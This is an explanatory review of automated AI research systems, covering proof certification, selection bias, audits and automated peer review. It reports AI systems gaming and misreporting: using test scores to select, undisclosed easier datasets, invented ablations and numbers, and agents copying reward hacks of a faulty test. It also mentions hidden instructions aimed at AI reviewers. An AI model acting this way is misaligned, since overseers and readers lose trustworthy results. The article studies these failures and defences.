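In early November 2026, an automated research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The system, built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run (The Quantum Insider, 2026, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*). The proof was certified by Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof against a small set of logical rules.

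The conjecture is about polynomials p of degree d that take a string of bits as input and always give a value between 0 and 1. It states that

$$\max_i\ \mathrm{Inf}_i(p)\ \ge\ \left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{d}\right)^{C}$$

Var(p) is how much the value varies over random inputs, Inf_i(p) is how much it typically changes when bit i flips, and C is a constant that works for every such polynomial. If the value varies much, some single bit must have a noticeable effect on it. The chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, so an ordinary computer can estimate it by reading the influential bits one after another. A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

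The certificate rules out a faulty step, but someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. If the person formalising the conjecture had let C depend on the polynomial, the statement would be trivial, because any polynomial that varies has a bit with some influence, and a large enough C makes the right-hand side smaller than that influence. Lean would certify this version too. A certificate for the statement about polynomials also doesn't cover the one about quantum computers, which needs a separate argument. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who posed the conjecture, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it, which covers what Lean can't check.

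Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the theorem matters. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses a different AI proof, which settled a question Yuen had left open in 2016. The question was how quickly the chance of winning falls when players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once. Yuen presumes the proof is correct, partly because of a reported Lean formalization. Yuen has loved the problem since graduate school, but says it is nowhere near the most important in the field.

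### Why the best score is too high

Most research loops have no proof checker and steer by a noisy score. Suppose that an agent tries ten ideas, none of which has any effect, and that chance moves each measured gain up or down with a standard deviation of one point. The ten gains average about zero, but the loop keeps the highest. For n independent ideas, the expected value of the highest is

$$E_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{\,n-1}\,dx$$

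where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a single gain falls below x. For ten ideas this comes to about 1.5 points, and for fifty to about 2.25. A reader who hears only about the best of fifty sees a gain that a single useless idea would reach about once in 80 tries.

When some ideas are better than others, picking the one with the best score still helps, but the score overstates the idea's true effect. If the true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of half a point, the best-scoring of ten ideas will show an average gain of 1.7 points. Its true effect will average about 0.34 points, a fifth of what the agent measured.

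The exaggerated score then distorts the next comparison. Suppose the agent has recorded a gain of 1.5 points for a useless change, and its next idea truly adds one point. If the agent compares the new score with the recorded one, it will keep the good idea only 31% of the time, rather than the 84% it would with an accurate record. A loop that optimises a noisy score can therefore accept false improvements and reject real ones.

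### What each remedy fixes

The easiest remedy is an untouched test set, because a candidate that won only by chance will on average show no gain on fresh data. The test set works only once. If the agent sees a disappointing test score and tries something else, it is using the test set as a second validation set.

Running each experiment four times with different random seeds halves the noise, so the best of ten useless ideas shows a gain of about 0.8 points instead of 1.5. But this only averages out the randomness of training. The botanist's 500 validation photographs are the same in every run, so a network that happens to suit them will keep its advantage however often the agent trains it.

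An agent can also get extra chances through the analysis. If it tries ten ideas and can choose among five measures of success for each, it has up to fifty chances to get a good result, although the measures will usually be correlated. Fixing the measure, the datasets and the threshold for success in advance removes these extra chances, but trying many ideas can still produce false successes. With ten useless ideas and a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false success is 40%. The standard correction is to divide the threshold by the number of attempts, which readers can do only if every attempt is reported.

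### Four pitfalls in two research systems

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether research systems make such mistakes in practice. It examined Agent Laboratory and AI-Scientist-v2, which can both go from an idea to a finished paper. The researchers invented a problem so that the language models could not have seen it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and the program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting it, for example that the row must have exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

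To test how each system chooses benchmarks, the researchers offered it 20 versions of the task, from very easy to very hard, under random names and in random order. They also supplied the best previous score on each version and asked the system to pick four. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs and took the first four on the list in 82% of those, so it seems mostly to have followed the list order. AI-Scientist-v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the previous scores, but only 18% when it couldn't, so its bias towards easy versions came from the scores.

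Data leakage happens when information from the test set gets into training. To check for it, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a perfect program should score only about 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. Four of AI-Scientist-v2's 20 runs scored between 97% and 100%. In those runs, the system had used a small part of the data or made up an easier dataset rather than looking at the test labels, and the finished paper didn't always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither.

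**Metric misuse.** The systems could report two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. The researchers corrupted the labels so that one measure fell more than the other. Neither system consistently picked the higher one. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs in which the instructions listed it first, whether or not it was higher. AI-Scientist-v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and substituted another metric, such as training loss.

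**Selection after the fact.** Both systems use a language model to pick the most promising of several experiments. The researchers gave the model five candidates ranked from best to worst on training and validation data, then swapped the test scores so that the best candidate had the worst test score and the worst had the best. The swap should not affect a sound selection.

| System | Picked the best candidate, before and after the swap | Picked the worst candidate, before and after the swap |
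|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% → 43.5% | 1% → 10% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 82% → 31.5% | 0% → 49% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores to make their selections, which defeats the purpose of a test set. Developers could fix this by hiding the test scores from the selection step. The experiment doesn't show how much the fault inflates results in ordinary papers, because the researchers deliberately made the validation and test scores disagree, and they usually agree.

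An audit of ordinary runs found a related fault. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) re-ran the programs behind 12 papers by AI-Scientist-v2, and in seven cases the score in the paper did not match the re-run. In four of these, the system had reported a score from a different experiment. One paper, for example, reports 25.39, but the program submitted with it had scored 22.79. The substituted score was usually better, though in one paper it was slightly worse.

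### How much logs and code reveal

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The model judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Pitfall | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
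| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The model performed at about chance when it saw only the paper. The contrast is largest for data leakage, but the study's design almost guaranteed that. The systems had produced no leaks, so the researchers planted them by changing the code and logs, and such changes can't be detected from a paper that describes a proper data split. The systems had produced many real faults in benchmark choice and selection after the fact, so the gains of 15 to 17 points there are a fairer guide. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with every machine-generated paper.

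### Cheating that spreads between agents

A system can also reward hack, which means raising its score by exploiting a flaw in the check. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how reward hacking spreads when agents see each other's work. The agents wrote code for programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. They could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or break their instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

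The shares below come from separate experiments. The "record" is a file in which agents could see their teammates' submissions from the previous round.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| An empty record, and a note that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record of honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
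| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw the cheats still copied them. Vaid offers two explanations. An "accepted" label may act as permission, and the agents often cited it in their written reasoning. Agents can also learn from the shared record how to pass a test that every correct program fails, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too. If the second explanation is right, deleting a cheat from the record should work better than labelling it.

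Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating was more persistent within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

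The models behaved very differently. All the OpenAI models in the study and two open models copied accepted cheats, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

All the problems were short programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates won't transfer directly to research systems, but the mechanism might. R&D-Agent's branches share their ideas and scores, and a high score in a shared record looks much like an "accepted" label. If one branch finds a flaw in the scoring code, the search will promote the exploit and show it to the other branches.

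### PaperClaw's contract

Several systems from 2026 try to build the checks into the loop. *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PaperClaw, which defines success before it runs anything. For each project, it writes a "Main Result" contract that names the baselines, the dataset, the main measure and the target outcome. It also sets criteria for supporting or refuting each hypothesis, which it may not loosen later. After each experiment, it records whether the hypothesis was supported, partially supported or refuted, or whether the result was inconclusive. It can add follow-up hypotheses only after a positive verdict, and at most two at a time.

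Fixing the criteria in advance removes much of the freedom to redefine success afterwards, but PaperClaw still selects which results to report. It stops when it judges that it has enough evidence for a paper, then writes the paper from the "strongest supported subset" of its hypotheses. If it tests twenty hypotheses and writes up the best three, those results could still be luck even if their criteria never changed, so the paper would need to list the other seventeen. The same system also writes the criteria and gives the verdicts, so it could choose criteria that are easy to meet.

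Ye and colleagues did not test whether the contract prevents false claims. They had Claude score example papers that each system's developers had posted online, and PaperClaw averaged 7.0 out of 10, against 4.0 to 4.8 for the others. The scores are hard to compare because the papers were on different topics, PaperClaw's had human guidance, and developers tend to post their better examples. PaperClaw also has a "simulated" mode for demonstrations, in which a language model generates plausible results without running an experiment, so the promise that it reports only results that "genuinely ran" holds only when this mode is off.

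### AutoResearchClaw's registry and pauses

AutoResearchClaw has better evidence for its checks. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry of every number the experiments produce. The writing agent can read the registry but not change it. After the agent drafts the paper, software extracts the numbers and looks each one up. If a number in the abstract or results has no match, the system rejects the draft. Elsewhere in the paper, it replaces an unmatched number with a visible placeholder. The system also checks each reference's identifier and title against four scholarly databases, and a language model then judges the reference's relevance. The system removes references that it classes as invented.

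To test the registry, Liu and colleagues ran the system on ten topics with and without it, taking the best of three attempts at each. Three papers scored well enough for acceptance with the registry, and five did without it. The researchers checked those five by hand and found that three contained numbers that no experiment had produced. By acceptance rate alone, the version without the registry would have looked better.

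A number can be in the registry and still be useless. In one study, AutoResearchClaw compared eight ways of estimating a model's accuracy, and all eight showed exactly zero error because the experiment was broken. The zeros were real measurements, so the paper passed. The system's software had warned that the conditions were identical, but the run continued.

People can catch this kind of failure, and AutoResearchClaw can pause for them. The researchers compared seven schedules of pauses on ten topics, of which these are four:

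| Schedule | Runs that produced a valid paper | Average quality (1–10) | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 8 of 10 | 4.03 | 2 of 8 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 10 of 10 | 5.03 | 5 of 10 |
| Six key decisions | 8 of 10 | 7.27 | 7 of 8 |
| Every stage | 10 of 10 | 5.19 | 5 of 10 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions work better than either full autonomy or constant supervision. The advantage over full autonomy is fairly convincing (p ≈ 0.04 in an exact test on the accepted papers), but the difference from constant supervision, 7 of 8 against 5 of 10, could easily be chance. No people took part in the experiment. The researchers had written the interventions beforehand, and some were quite specific, such as telling the system to check that its methods gave different results. The experiment therefore measures the value of good advice at the right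 moment, and a tired reviewer who just clicks "approve" would add much less.

### ScientistOne's chains of evidence

ScientistOne, from Google, extends the idea of a registry to other kinds of claim. Every number must trace back to a log entry, every citation to a real paper, every description of the method to the code, and every conclusion to claims already supported. The system first writes a draft that tags each factual claim with its source. Software confirms that the sources exist and that the main scores match, and a language model looks for exaggeration and unfair comparisons. The system then writes the paper from this draft and checks every claim again, because rewording can introduce errors.

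Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five automated research systems, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks were five optimisation problems from computer systems research, such as routing data cheaply between cloud providers.

| System | Score reproduced | Code flagged for breaking the task's rules | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
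| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

ScientistOne's team designed both the system and the audit, so the system's good results on these four checks are unsurprising. The team also had to adapt the other systems to the tasks, and it attributes most of AI-Scientist-v2's rule violations to a poor fit with those tasks. Some of AutoResearchClaw's mismatched scores came from missing files or differences in the scoring software rather than invention. Its three references counted as invented were all the same real paper under a wrong title, which its developers had typed into a built-in list and its citation checks evidently missed.

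The poor match between method and code in AutoResearchClaw's papers is harder to excuse. Its writing agent is given data about the experiments but not how the program works. One paper describes a fast approximate cost model and a special encoding for detecting conflicts that are not in the code, although its reported score was within about 3% of the true one. The registry checks only numbers, so it could not have caught the false description.

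The zeros reported for rule-breaking are too low. One task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. The official scoring program counted rows and characters but did not check that values stayed in the right columns, and AI-Researcher, DeepScientist and ScientistOne each independently wrote code that exploited the gap. The audit used five language-model judges and flagged a program only if most of them objected. It flagged AI-Researcher's program, but only two judges objected to DeepScientist's and one to ScientistOne's, so both were recorded as clean. The score was reproducible and its chain of evidence was intact, but it did not measure what the task was meant to test.

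The ScientistOne paper that failed the method check described a search guided by a language model, but its program was a fixed routing rule that never called one. Vague praise such as "near-optimal" passed the audit. The audit confirms that references exist, but not that they support the claims they are cited for. Meng and colleagues say that it doesn't assess novelty or scientific correctness.

When the evidence for an explanation is weak, a system can make a smaller claim. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes XCIENTIST, a system that can respond to weak or incomplete evidence by repairing the experiment or by limiting its conclusion to the method as a whole. In the second case, it could report that a new classifier works better without claiming to know which part of the classifier is responsible.

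### What strict checks cost

Strict checks also stop work that might have been good. In AutoResearchClaw's test of human pauses, 13 of the 70 runs produced no valid paper. Eleven of those failed at the drafting stage, where the system does not write a paper without a usable measurement. Stopping them was right, but some failed because software packages were missing or datasets did not load, which has nothing to do with the quality of the idea. Liu and colleagues propose letting such drafts continue with the problem stated at the top.

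False alarms are another problem. Given logs and code, Luo and colleagues' detector caught 78% of the faulty projects but flagged 30% of the sound ones. If a journal received 1,000 machine-written papers and 100 had one of these faults, the detector would flag 78 of them along with 270 sound papers. The detector could help an editor decide which papers to examine first, but a journal that rejected everything it flagged would mostly reject sound work.

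Stricter statistical tests require more computing time. Suppose that one of ten ideas really adds a point, the noise is again one point, and the agent corrects its 5% threshold for ten attempts. With one run per idea, it will detect the good idea only 6% of the time. With 16 runs per idea, it will detect it 92% of the time, but the 160 runs take about 42 hours at R&D-Agent's pace. A compromise is to run every idea once and then give the best three 16 fresh runs each. This takes 58 runs and finds the good idea a little over 60% of the time. Most of the failures happen because noise in the first run keeps the good idea out of the best three.

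## How the paper is written and reviewed

The AI Scientist writes up its results as a finished manuscript and then reviews it. Sakana AI released the first version in 2024 and the second, AI-Scientist-v2, in April 2025. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes both versions.

### From a log of results to a manuscript

The user must supply the first version with a template, a working program that trains a standard model, such as a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The system plans up to five experiments on this code and runs them in order. After each one, it writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal. The coding assistant Aider then uses the notes and plots to fill in a blank conference paper template, section by section.

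To find citations, the system searches the scholarly database Semantic Scholar in up to 20 rounds and compares the results with its draft. For each paper it decides to cite, it writes a short justification that later guides how it uses the reference. Finally, it edits the draft several times and tries up to five times to fix any errors that stop the document from compiling.

AI-Scientist-v2 needs no template. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree search in four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments and ablations. After each stage, a language model picks the best program to carry forward, and the system repeats that experiment with different random seeds to get averages and error bars. Each experiment saves its measurements to files, and a script plots them. A model that can read images inspects the plots. If it finds a missing legend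 or a misleading axis, the system marks the whole experiment as faulty and may try to repair it.

A reasoning model then writes the manuscript in one pass and revises it. The image-reading model checks that each figure agrees with its caption and the passages that mention it. The system also accounts for the page limit, so nobody has to trim the text. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

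Plots that a script draws from saved data are fairly hard to fabricate. The captions, claims and citations are easier to get wrong.

### Three papers at a workshop

The developers tested AI-Scientist-v2 by submitting three papers it had written for human review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative and unexpected results and received 43 submissions in total. Its organisers, the conference leadership and a university ethics board agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones, and could opt out of reviewing them.

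One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 was above the acceptance threshold and put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The developers then withdrew it, as arranged beforehand, because researchers had not yet agreed whether such papers belong in the scientific record. The other two papers fell below the threshold.

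People chose which papers to submit but did not edit them. The system generated about 20 ideas from the workshop's theme, and about 20 more after the developers changed the prompt to ask for real-world applications. The developers picked three of these roughly 40 ideas, ran each several times with different seeds, and submitted the best manuscript for each. According to Lu and colleagues, one criterion was that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, so people had already checked the code behind the submitted papers. Yamada and colleagues wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it would.

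The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and workshop papers often report preliminary work. One acceptance out of three is below the workshop's rate, but if three papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, one or none would be accepted about a fifth of the time. The developers judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

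The successful paper tests whether a neural network evaluates new arithmetic expressions better if training penalises large changes between its representations of successive symbols. The penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes made performance worse.

The developers examined the code and found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test sets. This is a serious fault in a study of new expressions, because testing on familiar ones could hide a real benefit. They also found a caption that described its figure incorrectly and a figure that contradicted the text. The paper did not cite the 1997 article that introduced this type of network.

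The paper was also unclear about where the penalty applied. The developers warned that readers might think it acted on the network's hidden states, when it acted on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each symbol. One of the two published reviews makes this mistake in its summary, and that reviewer gave the paper its highest score. The other reviewer thought it "quite likely" that they had not understood central parts of the work. The paper passed a real peer review, but the review did not establish that the finding was correct.

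### An outside test of the first version

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the first version of the system in early 2025, running it on a May 2024 release of GPT-4o. They asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products, and supplied a simple algorithm, a small dataset of film ratings and two starting ideas. The system generated ten more ideas.

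When Beel and colleagues tested The AI Scientist, it labelled all 12 ideas as novel, although several were well known. One that it had generated itself was micro-batching, an established way of training a model on small portions of data. The system checks novelty by searching Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds, and Beel and colleagues suspect that it matches keywords without understanding the papers it finds.

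Five of the 12 experiments (42%) never ran because of coding errors, and some that did run were invalid. In one, the system was supposed to compare several settings of a method for testing models with less computation, but the code used the same setting every time and never re-ran the baseline. The paper still reported that the method gave better results, although by design the method could only have saved energy.

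The system wrote papers about the seven experiments that ran. Four contained wrong or invented numbers, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The papers cited a median of five sources, and only five of the 34 citations were from 2020 or later. Even so, Beel and colleagues thought an undergraduate might pass a course with such a paper if the instructor did not look at the code. Each paper cost about $6 in model fees and took 3.5 hours of human work.

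The test covered one topic and one template and used a much older model than the current ones, so it doesn't show how often AI-Scientist-v2 fails. It does include an account of every attempt, which the workshop test left out.

### How well the automated reviewer agrees with people

The automated reviewer in the *Nature* paper runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. It follows the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading conference, and writes five independent reviews of a manuscript, each with scores, strengths, weaknesses and a verdict. The model then takes the role of an area chair, the person who weighs the reviews at a conference, and combines them into one decision.

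Lu and colleagues compared these decisions with ICLR's actual ones. They tested papers from 2025 separately because those decisions could not have been in o4-mini's training data. As a human benchmark, they used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees.

| | One human committee against another (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated reviewer against ICLR, 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer against ICLR, 2025 |
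|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Share of rejected papers that it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers that it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{FPR} + \text{FNR}}{2}$$

FPR is the false-positive rate and FNR is the false-negative rate. The human and 2025 columns both show 66%, and Lu and colleagues conclude from this measure that the automated reviewer performs about as well as people. But the human committee rejected half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted half of the papers that ICLR rejected. For a conference worried about a flood of weak papers, wrongly accepting papers is the worse mistake.

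The reviewer looks weaker when measured by plain accuracy. On the older papers, it was right 65% of the time, the same as if it had rejected every paper. On the 2025 papers, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 56% for rejecting every paper.

The reviewer also scored higher than the human committees on F1, which combines the share of good papers a judge accepts with the share of its accepted papers that are good (0.62 against 0.49 on the older papers). However, random decisions scored 0.47 on those papers, so F1 scores from the two conferences are hard to compare. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the papers came from different pools and say that no better human comparison exists.

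The researchers then used the reviewer to score papers that The AI Scientist had written with successive language models. Scores rose clearly with newer models and also rose with longer searches. Newer models also write better prose, so the higher scores do not show how much the research itself improved.

The reviewer's bias can also change direction. When Beel and colleagues gave the first version's reviewer ten human-written papers, including five that conferences had accepted, it rejected nine. It also rejected all seven of the system's own papers, but missed their most serious faults. Ten papers are too few to estimate an error rate, but an editor can't assume that two versions of a reviewer will apply the same standard.

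### Five judges, five verdicts

AI-Researcher, the University of Hong Kong system that did poorly in NovelSeek's comparison, starts from a set of reference papers. It drafts an outline from templates for the field, expands it section by section, and then uses checklists to look for errors and omissions. In *AI-Researcher* (NeurIPS 2025), Tang, Xia and colleagues used five language models as judges to compare the system's papers with 22 human-written ones on the same problems.

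| Judge | Machine papers rated comparable to the human one |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| o1-mini | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| Claude 3.7 | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| Claude 3.5 | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| o3-mini | 3 of 22 (14%) |

Tang, Xia and colleagues take these results as evidence that the system approaches the quality of top human research. The results fit at least as well with the view that the ratings depend on the judge. In recommender systems, GPT-4o and o1-mini rated every machine-written paper comparable, while o3-mini rated none of them comparable. The team recognises that a single judge could be biased.

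The code was weaker than the more generous verdicts suggest. A separate model used as a judge gave it an average of 2.65 out of 5 for correctness. In one case, a version of the system running on GPT-4o-series models built an ordinary image-recognition network with no diffusion component but labeled it a Diffusion Transformer, which is a type of image generator.

### Revising for a better score

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes a University of Tokyo system that works like a new research student. It takes one published paper and its code, looks for a limitation, and modifies the method until it beats the original. The developers tried it on three papers with their authors' permission. About one idea in ten succeeded for each paper.

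The system writes the method section first, based on the final code. It converts ablation results into tables automatically, which greatly reduced copying errors. It then revises the draft in three rounds. In each round, GPT-4o reviewers, borrowed from both versions of The AI Scientist, criticise the paper, and a writing agent responds.

During development, when a reviewer complained that a paper had too few ablations, the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent data did not solve the problem. Giving it a structured summary of the real experiments helped more, but at least two of the three released papers still describe minor experiments that never took place.

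This system starts revising its paper only after its experiments are over. Revision can make the method easier to follow or tone down an exaggerated claim, which helps the reader but doesn't change whether the method works. If the reviewer asks for evidence that doesn't exist, the system can only admit the gap if it revises honestly. But because the review score depends on the manuscript, inventing an ablation could also remove the complaint. To improve the finding, the system would have to go back to the laboratory stage and run another experiment in response to the criticism.

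Choosing between finished papers by score has a similar effect. The developers generated 18 papers and selected three by reading the text, results and code. For one of the original papers, the version they selected had a score of 6 from DeepReviewer, a language model trained to review papers. Two other versions contained more invented numbers and claims but scored 6.25 and 6.50, so automatic selection by score would have picked one of them.

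DeepReviewer's scores averaged 5.75 for the three selected papers and 5.30 for all 18. The averages for five earlier systems ranged from 2.75 to 4.50. Three papers by AI-Scientist-v2 had the lowest average, and none of them scored above 3.25. These were probably the workshop submissions. If so, DeepReviewer rated the successful one far lower than the human reviewers did, although its scores may reflect a stricter standard than a workshop's.

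Some of the system's false gains came from the experiments themselves. One task was to tell photographs of familiar categories from photographs of unfamiliar ones. The usual test program processes the two kinds in separate batches. The agent's code adjusted its results using statistics from each batch, which reflect the kind of photograph in that batch. The improvement was therefore invalid, and rewriting the paper could not have fixed it. The developers say an expert in the field would spot the error immediately.

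### FARS and its 166 papers

FARS, a system from the company Analemma, tries to prevent fabrication by separating the analysis of evidence from the writing. In *FARS* (2026), Tang, Sun and colleagues describe an analysis agent that first decides what the experiments support, then draws up a blueprint linking each central claim to its experiments, figures and sources. A writing agent drafts the paper from the blueprint, and the system then checks the draft's numbers against the saved results.

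The first public run began on 12 February 2026 and lasted 417 hours, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), which analyses 103 of the resulting papers. The run produced 166 short papers on 67 topics in artificial intelligence without human intervention. The developers supplied nine starting topics, but more than half of the papers fall outside them. The run cost about $186,000 including computing, or $1,120 per paper. The developers published every paper, so the collection shows typical output better than three hand-picked workshop submissions do.

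They also recruited volunteers, who wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. The reviewers had access to the code, logs and raw results, and were told to check claims against them. Reviewers used ICLR's scale, on which 6 is the threshold for acceptance, with allowances for short papers and negative results.

The papers' average score was 3.23, and no reviewer gave any of them more than a 6. Sixteen papers (11%) averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Only two of the 95 papers with at least two reviews averaged 6. The reviewers were not fully independent, since the published list of reviewers includes two of the system's six developers.

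Reviewers reported an integrity violation in 39 of the 140 papers (28%). The violations included described methods that were missing from the code, results that the logs did not support, and references that do not exist. The blueprint did not prevent these violations, and nobody can tell how many others it prevented without a comparison run that leaves it out.

The reviews also suggest that better writing alone would have a limited effect on ratings. Presentation got the highest average of the three quality scores, 2.46 out of 4, and contribution got the lowest, 2.00. Contribution was also more closely correlated with the overall rating (0.74) than presentation was (0.45). Almost all the reviews (93%) criticised the experiments, most often for using too few datasets or settings. Adding more would require further work in the laboratory stage.

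The developers compared FARS with six earlier systems using the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer that anyone can use online. FARS's papers scored 5.00 on average, while the earlier systems' averages ranged from 2.29 to 4.13. The systems worked on different problems, and two of the earlier ones contributed only three papers each, so the ranking is rough.

Tang, Sun and colleagues call the automated reviewer more lenient because its average score for FARS is well above the human average. However, it gave only 1.8% of the papers a 6 or higher, compared with 11% for the human reviewers. A conference that accepted every paper scoring 6 or higher would therefore have accepted fewer papers with the automated reviewer, despite its higher average.

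### A conference with machine authors and reviewers

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, required an AI system as the first author of every paper. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three language models reviewed each complete submission and scored it from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the machine reviews. The organisers used both sets of reviews to choose the 48 accepted papers.

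The three models' average scores differed widely, although they had the same instructions. GPT-5 averaged 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.23. On the papers that experts also read, GPT-5's scores differed from the human ones by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favourable ones.

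In other cases, the models' reviews agreed with the experts'. Reviews by a model and a human both criticized a study for using only two overlapping lines, simplified demand models and off-peak conditions. An economics professor praised a job-market simulation and found its results well supported. Bianchi and colleagues report that experts considered some of the work technically correct but lacking creativity.

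People had contributed more to the accepted papers than to the rest. Authors reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23% of submissions but only 15% of accepted papers. An automated search flagged at least one possibly invented reference in about 56% of submissions.

The University of Tokyo team submitted papers from an earlier version of its system, and the conference rejected them. The machine reviewers found the papers technically sound but criticised the small improvements, the lack of comparison with other methods and the thin theory. The team agreed with these criticisms, which suggests that an automated reviewer can recognise modest work when the text describes it honestly.

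### Can an automated reviewer act as a gate?

Dishonest text is harder to catch, as the Tokyo system's invented ablations and AutoResearchClaw's invented numbers show. The Tokyo team says *BadScientist* (Jiang et al., 2025) found much the same when it tested whether a research agent could fool model reviewers with convincing but unsound papers.

An author can also target an AI reviewer by hiding instructions to it in the manuscript. The Agents4Science organisers scanned for this with a separate program and accepted neither of the two papers it caught. This is evidence that the scanner works, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers can resist manipulation. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes AI as a possible remedy for the crisis in peer review, but one with its own problems.

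The case for using automated reviewers as a first filter is stronger. They are good at finding contradictions within a text. At Agents4Science, one of the three automated reviewers flagged a paper that gave the same statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table, and all three flagged another paper whose abstract did not match its content. The filter also reduced the number of papers that experts had to read from 253 to 79. It may have discarded some good papers, but how many is unknown because no expert read the other 174.

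The error rates in the *Nature* paper give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and its human reviewers would accept 320 of them. With the 2025 rates, the automated reviewer would pass 620 papers, including 266 of those 320. People would have 380 fewer papers to read, but the conference would lose 54 that they would have accepted. If the conference published everything that passed, 354 of the 620 papers (57%) would be ones that its human reviewers would have rejected.

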